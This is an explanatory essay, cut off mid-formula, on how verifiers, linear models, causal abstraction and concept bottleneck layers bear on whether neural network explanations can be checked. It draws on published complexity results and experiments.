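# Can enforced architectural structure make neural network explanations checkable?

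## What it means to check an explanation

A neural network is a function fitted to data through training. It turns an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into an output, such as a score for each label the image might have. People who rely on a network often want to know why it gave a particular output, and many researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretability, try to explain this. An explanation is checkable when someone can prove it true, or find a counterexample to it, without trusting whoever wrote it. This is usually infeasible for ordinary networks, so some researchers restrict the architecture before training to ensure that whatever function training produces has a form that makes certain claims about it easy to prove.

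The function works in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to each result. In symbols, layer i computes hᵢ = a(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where h₀ is the input. A very common activation is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. After training, the weights and biases are fixed, and anyone with a copy of the network can read them. But each ReLU is on or off depending on the input, and with thousands of them the function splits into so many cases that a person can learn almost nothing about what it does by reading the weights.

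Most explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are computed after training, for a network that was not designed to be explained. Popular tools such as LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients give each input feature an importance score. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tools assume the network behaves almost linearly near the input. Where that assumption fails, the scores can look plausible without being faithful, which means describing what the network computes. A network's design can also supply the explanation. In a model that only adds up weighted features, the list of weighted features is the calculation itself, so it is a faithful explanation.

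What it means to check an explanation depends on what the explanation claims. It may claim that certain features suffice for a single prediction, whatever values the other features take. For example, an applicant's income and existing debt might be enough to guarantee that a loan model refuses the application. An explanation may also claim that part of the network computes a particular function, such as the larger of two numbers. Or it may claim that an algorithm accounts for the network's accuracy over many inputs, meaning that the steps in the explanation are enough to guarantee that the network answers, say, 95% of cases correctly.

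The simplest way to check any of these is enumeration, which means running the function on every input in the declared domain (the set of inputs the claim covers). This is quick for a component with 20 binary inputs, which has about a million cases, but infeasible for images of 28 by 28 black-or-white pixels, of which there are 2⁷⁸⁴. A verifier or solver analyzes whole regions of inputs at once, and either proves the claim for a region or returns an input that violates it. Algebra on the weights works when the function is simple enough to handle as a formula, as when two linear layers multiply out into one. Someone can also write a proof that a reader or a proof-checking program can follow step by step, without running the network on every input.

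### Features that suffice

The claim about a single prediction has the cleanest theory. Let f be a classifier, x an input with n features, S a set of those features and D the declared domain. Then S is a sufficient explanation of the prediction f(x) if

f(z) = f(x) for every z in D that agrees with x on all the features in S.

This is also called a "sufficient reason" or an "abductive explanation". The choice of D determines which inputs a proof covers. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses binary features and lets D contain every possible input. Work on image classifiers usually limits D to inputs in which no feature differs from x by more than a small radius ε. With ε = 0.01, a proof covers no image in which a pixel outside S has changed by 0.02.

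The set of all features is always sufficient but uninformative, so researchers look for small sufficient sets. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of small. A sufficient explanation is subset-minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. It is cardinally-minimal if no other sufficient explanation has fewer features.

A subset-minimal explanation can be larger than a cardinally-minimal one. Suppose a model has four binary features with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, and answers yes when the weighted sum is at least 4. For the input in which all four features equal 1, fixing feature 1 guarantees a yes, because the sum is then at least 5. Fixing features 2 and 3 together also guarantees a yes, because the sum is then at least 4, but fixing only one of them does not. So both sets are subset-minimal, but only {1} is cardinally-minimal.

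A single prediction can also have many minimal explanations. If 21 people all vote yes in a majority vote, any 11 of those votes settle the result and no 10 do, so there are 352,716 minimal explanations, all the same size. Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that in the worst case the number grows in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of input features. A feature's absence from one minimal explanation is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores it.

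### The greedy search and the verifier

A simple procedure finds a subset-minimal explanation. It starts with S as the full set of n features and checks each feature once, removing it permanently if S would still be sufficient without it and keeping it otherwise. After n checks, every feature left in S was necessary for sufficiency when it was checked, and S can only have shrunk since then. Because shrinking S lets more features vary, removing any remaining feature would still make S insufficient, so the final set is subset-minimal.

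The explanation depends on the order in which features are tried. In the four-feature model, trying features 1, 2, 3, 4 in turn ends with {2, 4}, while the reverse order ends with {1}. The effect is also large on real images. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues got explanations averaging 153 pixels when they tried the least sensitive pixels first, and 231 when they took the pixels in their plain order.

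*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing each feature separately and dropping all those that pass saves time but is unsound, because features that are irrelevant one at a time may matter jointly. In the toy model, for example, any one of the four features can vary freely without changing the answer, but if all four vary, the sum can drop to zero.

Each question in the search goes to a verifier. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives a general definition of *neural network verification* as checking whether a property holds for every input in a given set. Here the property is that the label stays the same. Many verifiers check this by computing bounds. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues illustrate the method with a three-input network that, on the input (0, 1, 1), gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. If the proposed explanation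 is features 2 and 3, both stay at 1 while feature 1 may take any value from 0 to 1. A hidden neuron with weights 2, 2 and 1 then lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such intervals forward puts class 1 between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. Because these ranges do not overlap, this one calculation shows that the label stays the same for all of the infinitely many values of feature 1, so the explanation is sufficient.

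In larger networks the intervals become loose because they ignore that many neurons depend on the same inputs, so the ranges can overlap even where no counterexample exists. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the standard remedy, branch-and-bound. The verifier picks a ReLU that could be on or off, computes tighter bounds for each case, and splits again wherever the bounds are still inconclusive. It also searches for counterexamples as it goes. The number of cases can double with each split, so users set a time limit, and a query may end without an answer.

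When the verifier times out, the search has to keep the feature it was testing, so the explanation is still sufficient but may no longer be minimal. De Palma and colleagues show this on a small network for a breast-cancer dataset with nine features. Their search kept three features, one because the verifier found a counterexample and two only because time ran out.

### Why the general case is hard

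Computer scientists call a problem tractable, roughly, if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class coNP contains yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short proof that anyone can check quickly. Sufficiency is such a question. To refute a proposed explanation, it is enough to exhibit one input that agrees with x on S and gets a different label, and to run the network on it once. For a "yes", nobody knows of a short proof that works in general. A coNP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, and a polynomial algorithm for it would imply P = NP, which most researchers do not expect. (The class NP is the mirror image, with short proofs for "yes". Authors who describe verification as a hunt for a counterexample call the same problem NP-complete.)

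The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, adds an initial choice, so that solving a problem involves deciding whether some choice works in every possible case. Finding a smallest explanation has this form because it involves deciding whether some set of at most k features leaves the prediction unchanged however the other features are filled in. Even a machine that could instantly tell whether a given set suffices would still have to find the right set among exponentially many.

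Barceló and colleagues classified three kinds of model. They use "perceptron" to mean a network with no hidden layers, which computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold. Their results for decision trees hold for a slightly broader class of branching diagrams.

| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set of features suffice? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
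| Does some set of at most k features suffice? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other features give "yes"? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

(#P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP, and theorists believe it to be harder than Σ₂ᵖ.)

Explanations of a perceptron are easy to check because each feature contributes to the sum separately. Testing whether a set S of features suffices takes one evaluation of the sum, with every other feature at its most damaging value. To find a smallest sufficient set, one can rank the features by how much the sum could drop if each varied, then fix the top k for increasing k until they suffice. This works because if the top k do not suffice, no other k features will. The argument extends to any sum of one-feature functions, provided the worst value of each can be found.

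Hidden layers destroy this separation. A single ReLU can act as a logic gate. For inputs of 0 and 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND, so a network can encode any Boolean formula. For an input on which the formula is true, the empty set of features is sufficient exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. Checking that is a standard coNP-complete problem. Barceló and colleagues note that their hardness results hold even for a small, fixed number of layers, so making a network shallow is not enough to avoid them.

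These worst-case results show that some networks are hard cases, but a particular trained network may be much easier. Some questions are also hard for linear models. Counting is as hard for perceptrons as for multilayer networks. Bassan, Amir and Katz also prove that it is coNP-complete, even for a perceptron, to check whether a set of features settles the prediction on every input rather than on one given input.

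### How far verifiers get on ordinary networks

Since 2020 an annual competition has measured how well verifiers do in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* and still describe neural network verification as an open problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds computed on a graphics processor with branch-and-bound. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, but the organisers generally do not know the right answer beforehand. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input, and the organisers run the network on it. They can therefore check a counterexample without trusting the tool that found it, but accepting an answer of "proved" means trusting the verifier's code.

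Another, smaller gap is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run in finite precision. The label given to an input very close to the boundary between two labels may therefore depend on the software. For this reason, the organisers fixed one software version. They also put counterexamples that break the output condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in a separate category, which earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

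An explanation can take hundreds of verifier calls, one for each feature. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues reduce the time this takes by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose output ranges enclose the original's. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. On an MNIST network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, an explanation took 122 seconds on average with merging and 208 seconds without it. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, it took 10,235 seconds (nearly three hours) with merging and six and a half hours without it.

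The same experiments tested Anchors and SIS, two post-hoc methods that use sampling to pick out supposedly sufficient features. The sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The sets from SIS were sufficient for 22%, 6% and 0%. The test is harsh, since both methods aim only at near-sufficiency, but it shows that their output does not guarantee sufficiency.

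Looser bounds make it faster to compute an explanation, but the result may not be minimal. Boumazouza and colleagues bound how much a whole batch of features could shift the result together, so they can drop many at once. On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, their method returned a sufficient set averaging 322 features in 7.4 seconds. An earlier exact method, VeriX+, took 185 seconds and returned 338. When they added a final exact pass to guarantee minimality, their time rose to 138 seconds. On a compact residual network for CIFAR-10, exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory. The approximate method finished, but it could drop only about 476 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving more than half the image as the explanation.

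De Palma and colleagues give the clearest picture of how the cost grows with size. These are their average times for one MNIST image with their fastest algorithm, FaVeX:

| Network | ReLUs | Parameters | Radius ε | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 | 20 | 31,000 | 0.1 | 21 seconds |
| Two hidden layers of 50 | 100 | 157,000 | 0.2 | 48 seconds |
| Three-layer convolutional | about 25,000 | 218,000 | 0.25 | 10 minutes |
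| Seven-layer convolutional | about 230,000 | 17 million | 0.25 | 74 minutes |

The ReLU and parameter counts for the convolutional networks are for colour images, which are slightly larger than MNIST digits. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the radius changes and the last two rows use a weaker kind of explanation. This weaker kind sorts features into those the verifier proved irrelevant, those for which it found a counterexample, and those it could not decide. On the largest network, the explanation covered 457 of 784 pixels on average, 249 of them undecided. Ordinary explanations, which have no separate category for undecided features, took far longer to compute on that network. FaVeX needed about four hours per MNIST image and seven per CIFAR-10 image, and it found no counterexamples, so it could not show that any single pixel was needed. The averages for this network come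 from only three images per dataset. Both convolutional networks had also been trained in a way meant to make robustness easier to prove, and networks without that training would probably do worse.

On unrestricted networks, then, sufficiency can be proved at moderate sizes if one accepts sets too large to tell a reader much. Proving subset-minimality is feasible only at smaller sizes, and none of these three methods tries to guarantee a cardinally-minimal set. The perceptron avoids the difficulty because its features never interact, but this also makes it too weak for many of the tasks people give to neural networks. Many architectures lie between the two. Which restrictions on a network make the hard cases easy, and what is lost by imposing them?

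## Linearity: what it guarantees and what is lost without it

The strictest restriction is to make the whole model linear, so that its score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If feature i has weight wᵢ, changing it by d changes the score by wᵢd, whatever the values of the other features. The weights therefore describe the model equally well at every input.

### A linear classifier explained by hand

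A classifier with four binary features, weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, and a bias of −6 outputs "yes" when its score is at least 0. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the score is 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 − 6 = 5. Because every weight is positive, changing a feature from 1 to 0 lowers the score by that feature's weight. The output therefore stays "yes" as long as the weights of the features allowed to vary add up to no more than 5.

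The search frees the features with the smallest weights first, so that it can free as many as possible. Freeing feature 4 lowers the lowest possible score to 4, and then freeing feature 3 lowers it to 2. Also freeing feature 2 would lower it to −1, so the search stops with features 1 and 2 still fixed. The table gives the lowest possible score for this set and some others.

| Features held at 1 | Lowest possible score | Sufficient? |
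|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | no |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | yes |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | no |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | yes |

Feature 1 has the largest weight but does not suffice alone, so no single feature does. The set {1, 2} is cardinally-minimal, tied with {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Freeing feature 1 first uses the whole allowance of 5 and leaves {2, 3, 4}, which is subset-minimal but larger than {1, 2}.

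Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, prove that this recipe always finds a smallest explanation. Let δᵢ be the difference between what feature i currently contributes to the score and the least it could contribute. A set of features suffices if the δᵢ of the features outside it add up to no more than the score. (They require a score strictly above 0 for "yes", so in their version the sum must be less than the score, and {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4} would fail.) Choosing which features to free is a knapsack problem, which is hard in general but easy here because every feature counts as one item, so it takes little more than sorting the features by δ. They also give an algorithm that lists the subset-minimal explanations one at a time, with only a short wait between them, which helps when there are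 too many to list in full.

The same method works for continuous features, because their worst value is always at one end of their range. It also works for naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply one probability per feature, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In one example from the paper, a classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from whether they like each of four stations. For a listener who likes only the first and third, it predicts "young", and the listener's opinions on the first two stations are enough to guarantee that prediction. The third station has δ = 0, because liking it already counts against "young" and changing that opinion could only make the prediction more secure.

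Even for a linear model, a guarantee that covers every input can require a long explanation. The explanation can be shorter if the prediction only has to hold for most ways of filling in the other features. In the four-feature example, fixing feature 1 alone gives "yes" in seven of the eight cases. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that such explanations can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest exact ones. But computing the exact share of cases in which the prediction holds is the counting problem that is hard even for perceptrons.

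### Attribution scores for models that are not linear

SHAP and integrated gradients apply the format of a linear explanation, one number per feature, to any model. Both compare the input x with a baseline, which may be a single reference input or a distribution such as the training data. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to x and adds up each feature's contribution to the change in output along the way. SHAP averages, over many combinations of the other features, the effect of revealing a feature's value.

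People often read these numbers as answers to what-if questions. They take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that the feature does not matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many model classes this reading can be no better than guessing. Their proof applies to any method with two properties:

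- The method is complete if the scores of all the features add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the output at x minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. ("Linear" here describes the method, and the model can be anything.)

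The theorem applies to someone who sees only the scores and must decide between two hypotheses about how the output depends on feature j within a distance δ of its present value, for example that it rises or that it falls. It assumes that the baseline puts some weight on values of feature j outside that neighbourhood, and that the model class is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Under these assumptions, for any decision rule, the worst-case probabilities of being right when each hypothesis is true add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves.

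A model with one feature shows why. Let the input be 0 and the baseline be 1. Model A computes f(z) = −z. Its output is 0 at the input and −1 at the baseline, so completeness requires a score of 0 − (−1) = 1. Model B computes f(z) = z up to z = 0.1 and then falls in a straight line to −1 at z = 1. It has the same outputs as model A at the input and the baseline, so its score is also 1. But near the input, raising the feature lowers A's output and raises B's, and the score cannot be used to tell the two models apart. One can pair any behaviour near the input with any score by changing the function elsewhere. The linearity property extends the construction to models with many features.

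The example also shows why a guarantee of linearity is useful. If we know that the model is linear, we can divide the score by the change from baseline to input, 1 ÷ (−1), and get the correct slope of −1. The same calculation for model B gives −1, but its true slope at the input is +1.

The theorem is about the worst models in a class, and attribution scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then measuring how the output changed when they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether attribution scores could predict whether raising the feature helps more than lowering it, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look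 only near the input, such as the plain gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data but were also close to guessing on images. The failure therefore also occurs in trained networks, but the results do not show that the scores are miscalculated. The scores correctly divide up the difference between f(x) and the baseline average, which is a different task from predicting the effect of a small change in one feature.

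They propose stating the question precisely and testing it on the model directly. To test whether a feature matters within some range, one can run the model at n random points in that range and report an effect only if the output changes. A reported effect is always real, because it comes with an example that anyone can rerun. The test can miss a real effect, but they bound this risk for models whose output cannot change faster than a known rate L. Suppose L = 1 and the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting the effect with five runs. For ten features that vary together, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct tests therefore work well for questions about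 a few features of any model, but they do not remove the difficulty that verifiers face when hundreds of features vary at once.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Linearity matters in a different way for explanations of what happens inside a network. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network carries out a given algorithm. Under this theory, the network does so if changing part of its internal state affects its output in the same way that changing the corresponding intermediate variable affects the algorithm's output.

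*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with an algorithm that takes four inputs, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and outputs "yes" if the two checks agree. In the paper's small hand-built network, two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). These are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so the pair of units holds the result of the first check. To test this, one runs the network on a second input, copies the values of these two units into a run on the first input, and compares the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of swaps on which the network and algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

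Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues recount that an earlier search through the units of a network trained on this task found no match, but that rotating the space of hidden states, which replaces the units with weighted sums of units, revealed one. A function like this rotation is called an alignment map. It must be invertible so that researchers can translate a hidden state into new coordinates, swap some of them, and translate back. Researchers usually train the map to make the swaps succeed, and usually restrict it to linear functions.

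The definition of causal abstraction does not require that restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it, nearly any network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs always produce different hidden states;
- each layer has, for every output, some state that produces it;
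- the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a hidden state identifies the input, so the map can compute the algorithm's variables from that state and store them in separate coordinates. The third assumption means that, after a swap, the inverse map can return a hidden state that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. Because the map then carries out the algorithm, the match is no evidence that the network does.

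Their experiments show that such maps can be trained in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. On the matching task above, linear maps worked well in the early layers of a small trained network and much less well in the third. From this, a researcher might conclude that the two checks are easy to locate only in the early layers. With a nonlinear map, the difference between layers vanished. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

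The second task used Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical item, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size.

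Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, they learn almost nothing from a match. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise.

One reply is that requiring linear maps makes the claim informative again, and some of the same experiments support this. For the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. The researchers find this suggestive but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument. They also found that a nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data, so testing on new material exposes at least some uninformative matches.

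Geiger and colleagues build their response on this last point. They accept that, on a minimal definition, a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, since the map lets a person control the output. But they argue that a match explains something only if it helps predict behaviour on untried inputs. A variable that the network uses in a simple form is more likely to pass that test, which is a reason to use linear maps beyond convenience. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models behaved on altered versions of a task.

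The restriction is harder to defend if networks store some variables nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position. When the same symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along one line, so no linear map can put them in separate coordinates. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence for nonlinear encoding, including work on language models, so whether these models encode variables nonlinearly is still in dispute.

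*Parasite Features* also weakens the case for linear maps, by showing that they too can find variables that a network does not use. Its hypothetical example is a language model with an internal direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An added neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose one swaps the coordinate at 45 degrees between this neuron and the verb direction, between a sentence about a man and a sentence about a woman. Half of the difference in the idle neuron is then added to the verb direction, which can turn "is" into "are". The result wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose the form of the verb. Linear maps trained for the paper also found spurious variables of this kind in real pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit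 addition. Matching the network's behaviour under such swaps is necessary for an explanation to be faithful, but not sufficient, even when the map is linear.

All of these problems arise because someone has to search for the map after training. If the architecture fixed in advance which units hold which variable, no one would have to choose a map. Ordinary training does not produce this arrangement. Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of matching between variables and units, and matching them directly, without a map, generally scored worst.

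### Equally good models that rank features differently

Even in a linear model, the weights describe only that model. If two features always have equal values in the training data, the scores 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ are identical on every training example, yet the first model gives more weight to feature 1 and the second to feature 2. Each model's weights rank its features faithfully, but the data give no reason to prefer either ranking.

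Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features by importance. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do. It is stable if it is the same for every equally good model that training might produce. It is complete if it has no ties (Bilodeau and colleagues use the word differently). If two of these models order a pair of features in opposite ways, no ranking can have all three properties. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

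The proof is short, so the result's importance depends almost entirely on how often such pairs of models occur. The paper argues that they are unavoidable when two correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training method has some randomness but no built-in preference between the features. Each ranking of the two features then comes up half the time. The paper's survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. The paper gives the example of a lender whose data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which tend to be strongly correlated. The lender might name income as the main reason for refusing a loan after one training run and the debt ratio after the next.

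The paper's main linear case is the lasso, a way of fitting linear models that sets many weights to exactly zero. The paper treats the lasso as keeping one feature from each correlated group and dropping the rest, which makes the kept feature infinitely more important than the others. This is an idealisation, since the lasso can keep several features when the correlation is moderate. With near-duplicates, however, a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. A linear fit with a single best solution always gives the same weights on the same data, and the paper lists deterministic training as an exception to its result. But a fresh sample from the same population can reverse which of two correlated features ranks higher.

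The proposed solution is to give up completeness by training many models, averaging their attribution scores, and reporting a tie where the average does not separate two features. In tests on synthetic data, averaging over 25 models cut the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%. Some pairs need more models. In a breast-cancer dataset, the order of the least stable pair still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models and stopped flipping only with 50. The averaged ranking describes what the training method tends to produce, so an applicant who wants to know why the deployed model refused a loan still needs an explanation of that model.

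## Concept layers: an exact sum over features that may be misnamed

A linear model is easy to check, but its explanation is only as readable as its features, and a weight on one pixel of a photograph tells a reader almost nothing. Concept layers keep the linear last step and give it better features. A deep network first computes a short list of numbers h₁(x), …, hₖ(x), each meant to measure something a person could name, such as wing colour. The output is then a weighted sum of these numbers:

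f(x) = θ₁h₁(x) + … + θₖhₖ(x) + b.

Suppose a classifier scores photographs for "crow" using three concept units, each with a value between 0 and 1. For one photograph, "black wings" is 0.9, "hooked beak" is 0.2 and "red breast" is 0.1. The weights are 4, 1 and −3, and the constant b is −1. Multiplying each value by its weight gives 3.6, 0.2 and −0.3, and adding these to the constant gives a score of exactly 2.5. Anyone can repeat this sum, which is the network's last step, and use it to work out correctly how changing a unit would change the score. For example, setting "black wings" to 0 lowers the score to −1.1, which turns a "yes" into a "no".

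The methods for linear models also apply to the concept units. If "black wings" stays at 0.9 and the other two units may take any value from 0 to 1, the score can fall to 3.6 − 3 − 1 = −0.4, so "black wings" alone is not a sufficient explanation. Holding "red breast" at 0.1 as well keeps the score at 2.3 or more, so those two units together are sufficient. But the declared domain is a set of concept values, not of photographs. Finding out how far the units can move when the pixels change would require running a verifier on an ordinary deep network.

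Every number in this example would stay the same if the first unit really measured how dark the whole photograph is. The architecture guarantees the arithmetic from the units to the output, but it has no bearing on whether a unit's name describes what it measures.

### Where the concepts and weights come from

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used concepts defined by people. They trained a network to predict 112 labelled attributes from bird photographs, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then to choose among 200 species by applying a single linear layer to those attributes. Another network graded knee arthritis from X-rays by first predicting ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. It calculated the grade from these concepts with a small three-layer network, so the grade is not an exact sum over them. Both designs let a user correct a concept. For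 example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change the value of that unit and see the new grade.

There are three ways to train such a network. In independent training, the label predictor (the part that turns concepts into an answer) learns from the true concept labels and receives the units' outputs only after training. In sequential training, the units learn their concepts first, and the label predictor then learns from their outputs. In joint training, both parts learn together, and a constant sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors.

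On the bird photographs, a standard network misclassified 17.5%, the joint version 19.9% and the independent version 24.0%. On the X-rays, the concept layer did not reduce accuracy. The joint version's typical error was 0.42 grades, slightly below the standard network's 0.44.

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposes networks that differ in two ways. They can learn their concepts without labels, and a second network computes the weights for each input, so that f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x). The sum is still exact, but the weights may no longer show how much the output would change if a feature changed. For example, if a single feature x has weight θ(x) = x, then f(x) = x². At x = 3, the weight is 3 and the feature contributes 9, which is the whole output. Raising x to 3.1 raises the output by 0.61, about twice the 0.3 that a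 fixed weight of 3 would give.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, without further constraints, such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network, so they add a training penalty on the gap between the weights and the true slopes, which in this example is 6 − 3 = 3. The penalty pushes the network to behave linearly around its training inputs but doesn't guarantee that it will do so around new ones. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 99.1% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting. The learned concepts have no names until someone assigns them by looking at the images that activate each unit most. One MNIST unit, for instance, seemed to respond to diagonal strokes.

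### Units that carry more than their names

One way to check a unit's name is to compare its output with human labels on images held back from training. Koh and colleagues did this and found that the bird units were wrong about 3% of the time. They caution that a network relying on spurious correlations can still score well if the test images share them. Their bird labels make this more likely, because they gave every bird the attributes that most of its species had in the data. If most crows in the data have black wings, every photograph of a crow is labelled "black wings", whatever it shows. The "black wings" unit can therefore score well by recognising crows from any clue.

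A unit can also be accurate and still carry extra information in its exact value, which researchers call leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts alone don't distinguish them. But the network may give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs. The label predictor can then use the difference to identify the animal.

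Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training X-ray networks with only one concept each. A predictor given the true value of that concept had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. With joint training, the errors were 0.44 to 0.50. The best jointly trained network was almost as accurate as one with all ten concepts (0.42), even though its concept was one of the two whose true values were least informative. Its concept unit must have been passing on much more than that concept. Independent and sequential training gave errors much closer to those from the true values, so they attributed the leakage mainly to joint training.

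Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that sequential training also leaks information. They trained two units, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on MNIST digits from which they had removed every 4 and 5. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even. A second network, trained only on the two units' outputs, still classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy. It could do this because the units output probabilities, which vary with how close an image lies to the concept's boundary and so show roughly where the image lies relative to the others.

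The table compares this result with three others from the same paper.

| Task | Concepts available | Accuracy from true concepts | Accuracy from concept units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit | "is a 4" and "is a 5", both always false | 50% (chance) | 69% |
| Are at least two of three numbers positive? | the signs of two of them | 75% | over 90% |
| Synthetic two-class problem | three exclusive categories | 74.5% | 95.9% |
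| Odd or even digit | 100 random divisions of the images | 78% | 92% |

Only the second row used joint training. In the third, changing the activation function on the concept units lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%, with the same concepts and data. A concept layer's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts matter to the task. The last row also supports this, since its "concepts" have no meaning.

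Other evidence concerns where in the image the units get their information. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a unit, and found that the "wing pattern" unit depended on the whole bird and the "leg color" unit did not depend on the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise found that networks could predict an attribute of a bird part when the part wasn't visible. This evidence is weaker because saliency maps are themselves post-hoc explanations, one of the methods was integrated gradients, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that such maps don't suit concept layers well.

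Recent work measures leakage in terms of information. In the version that *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, the leakage of concept i is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

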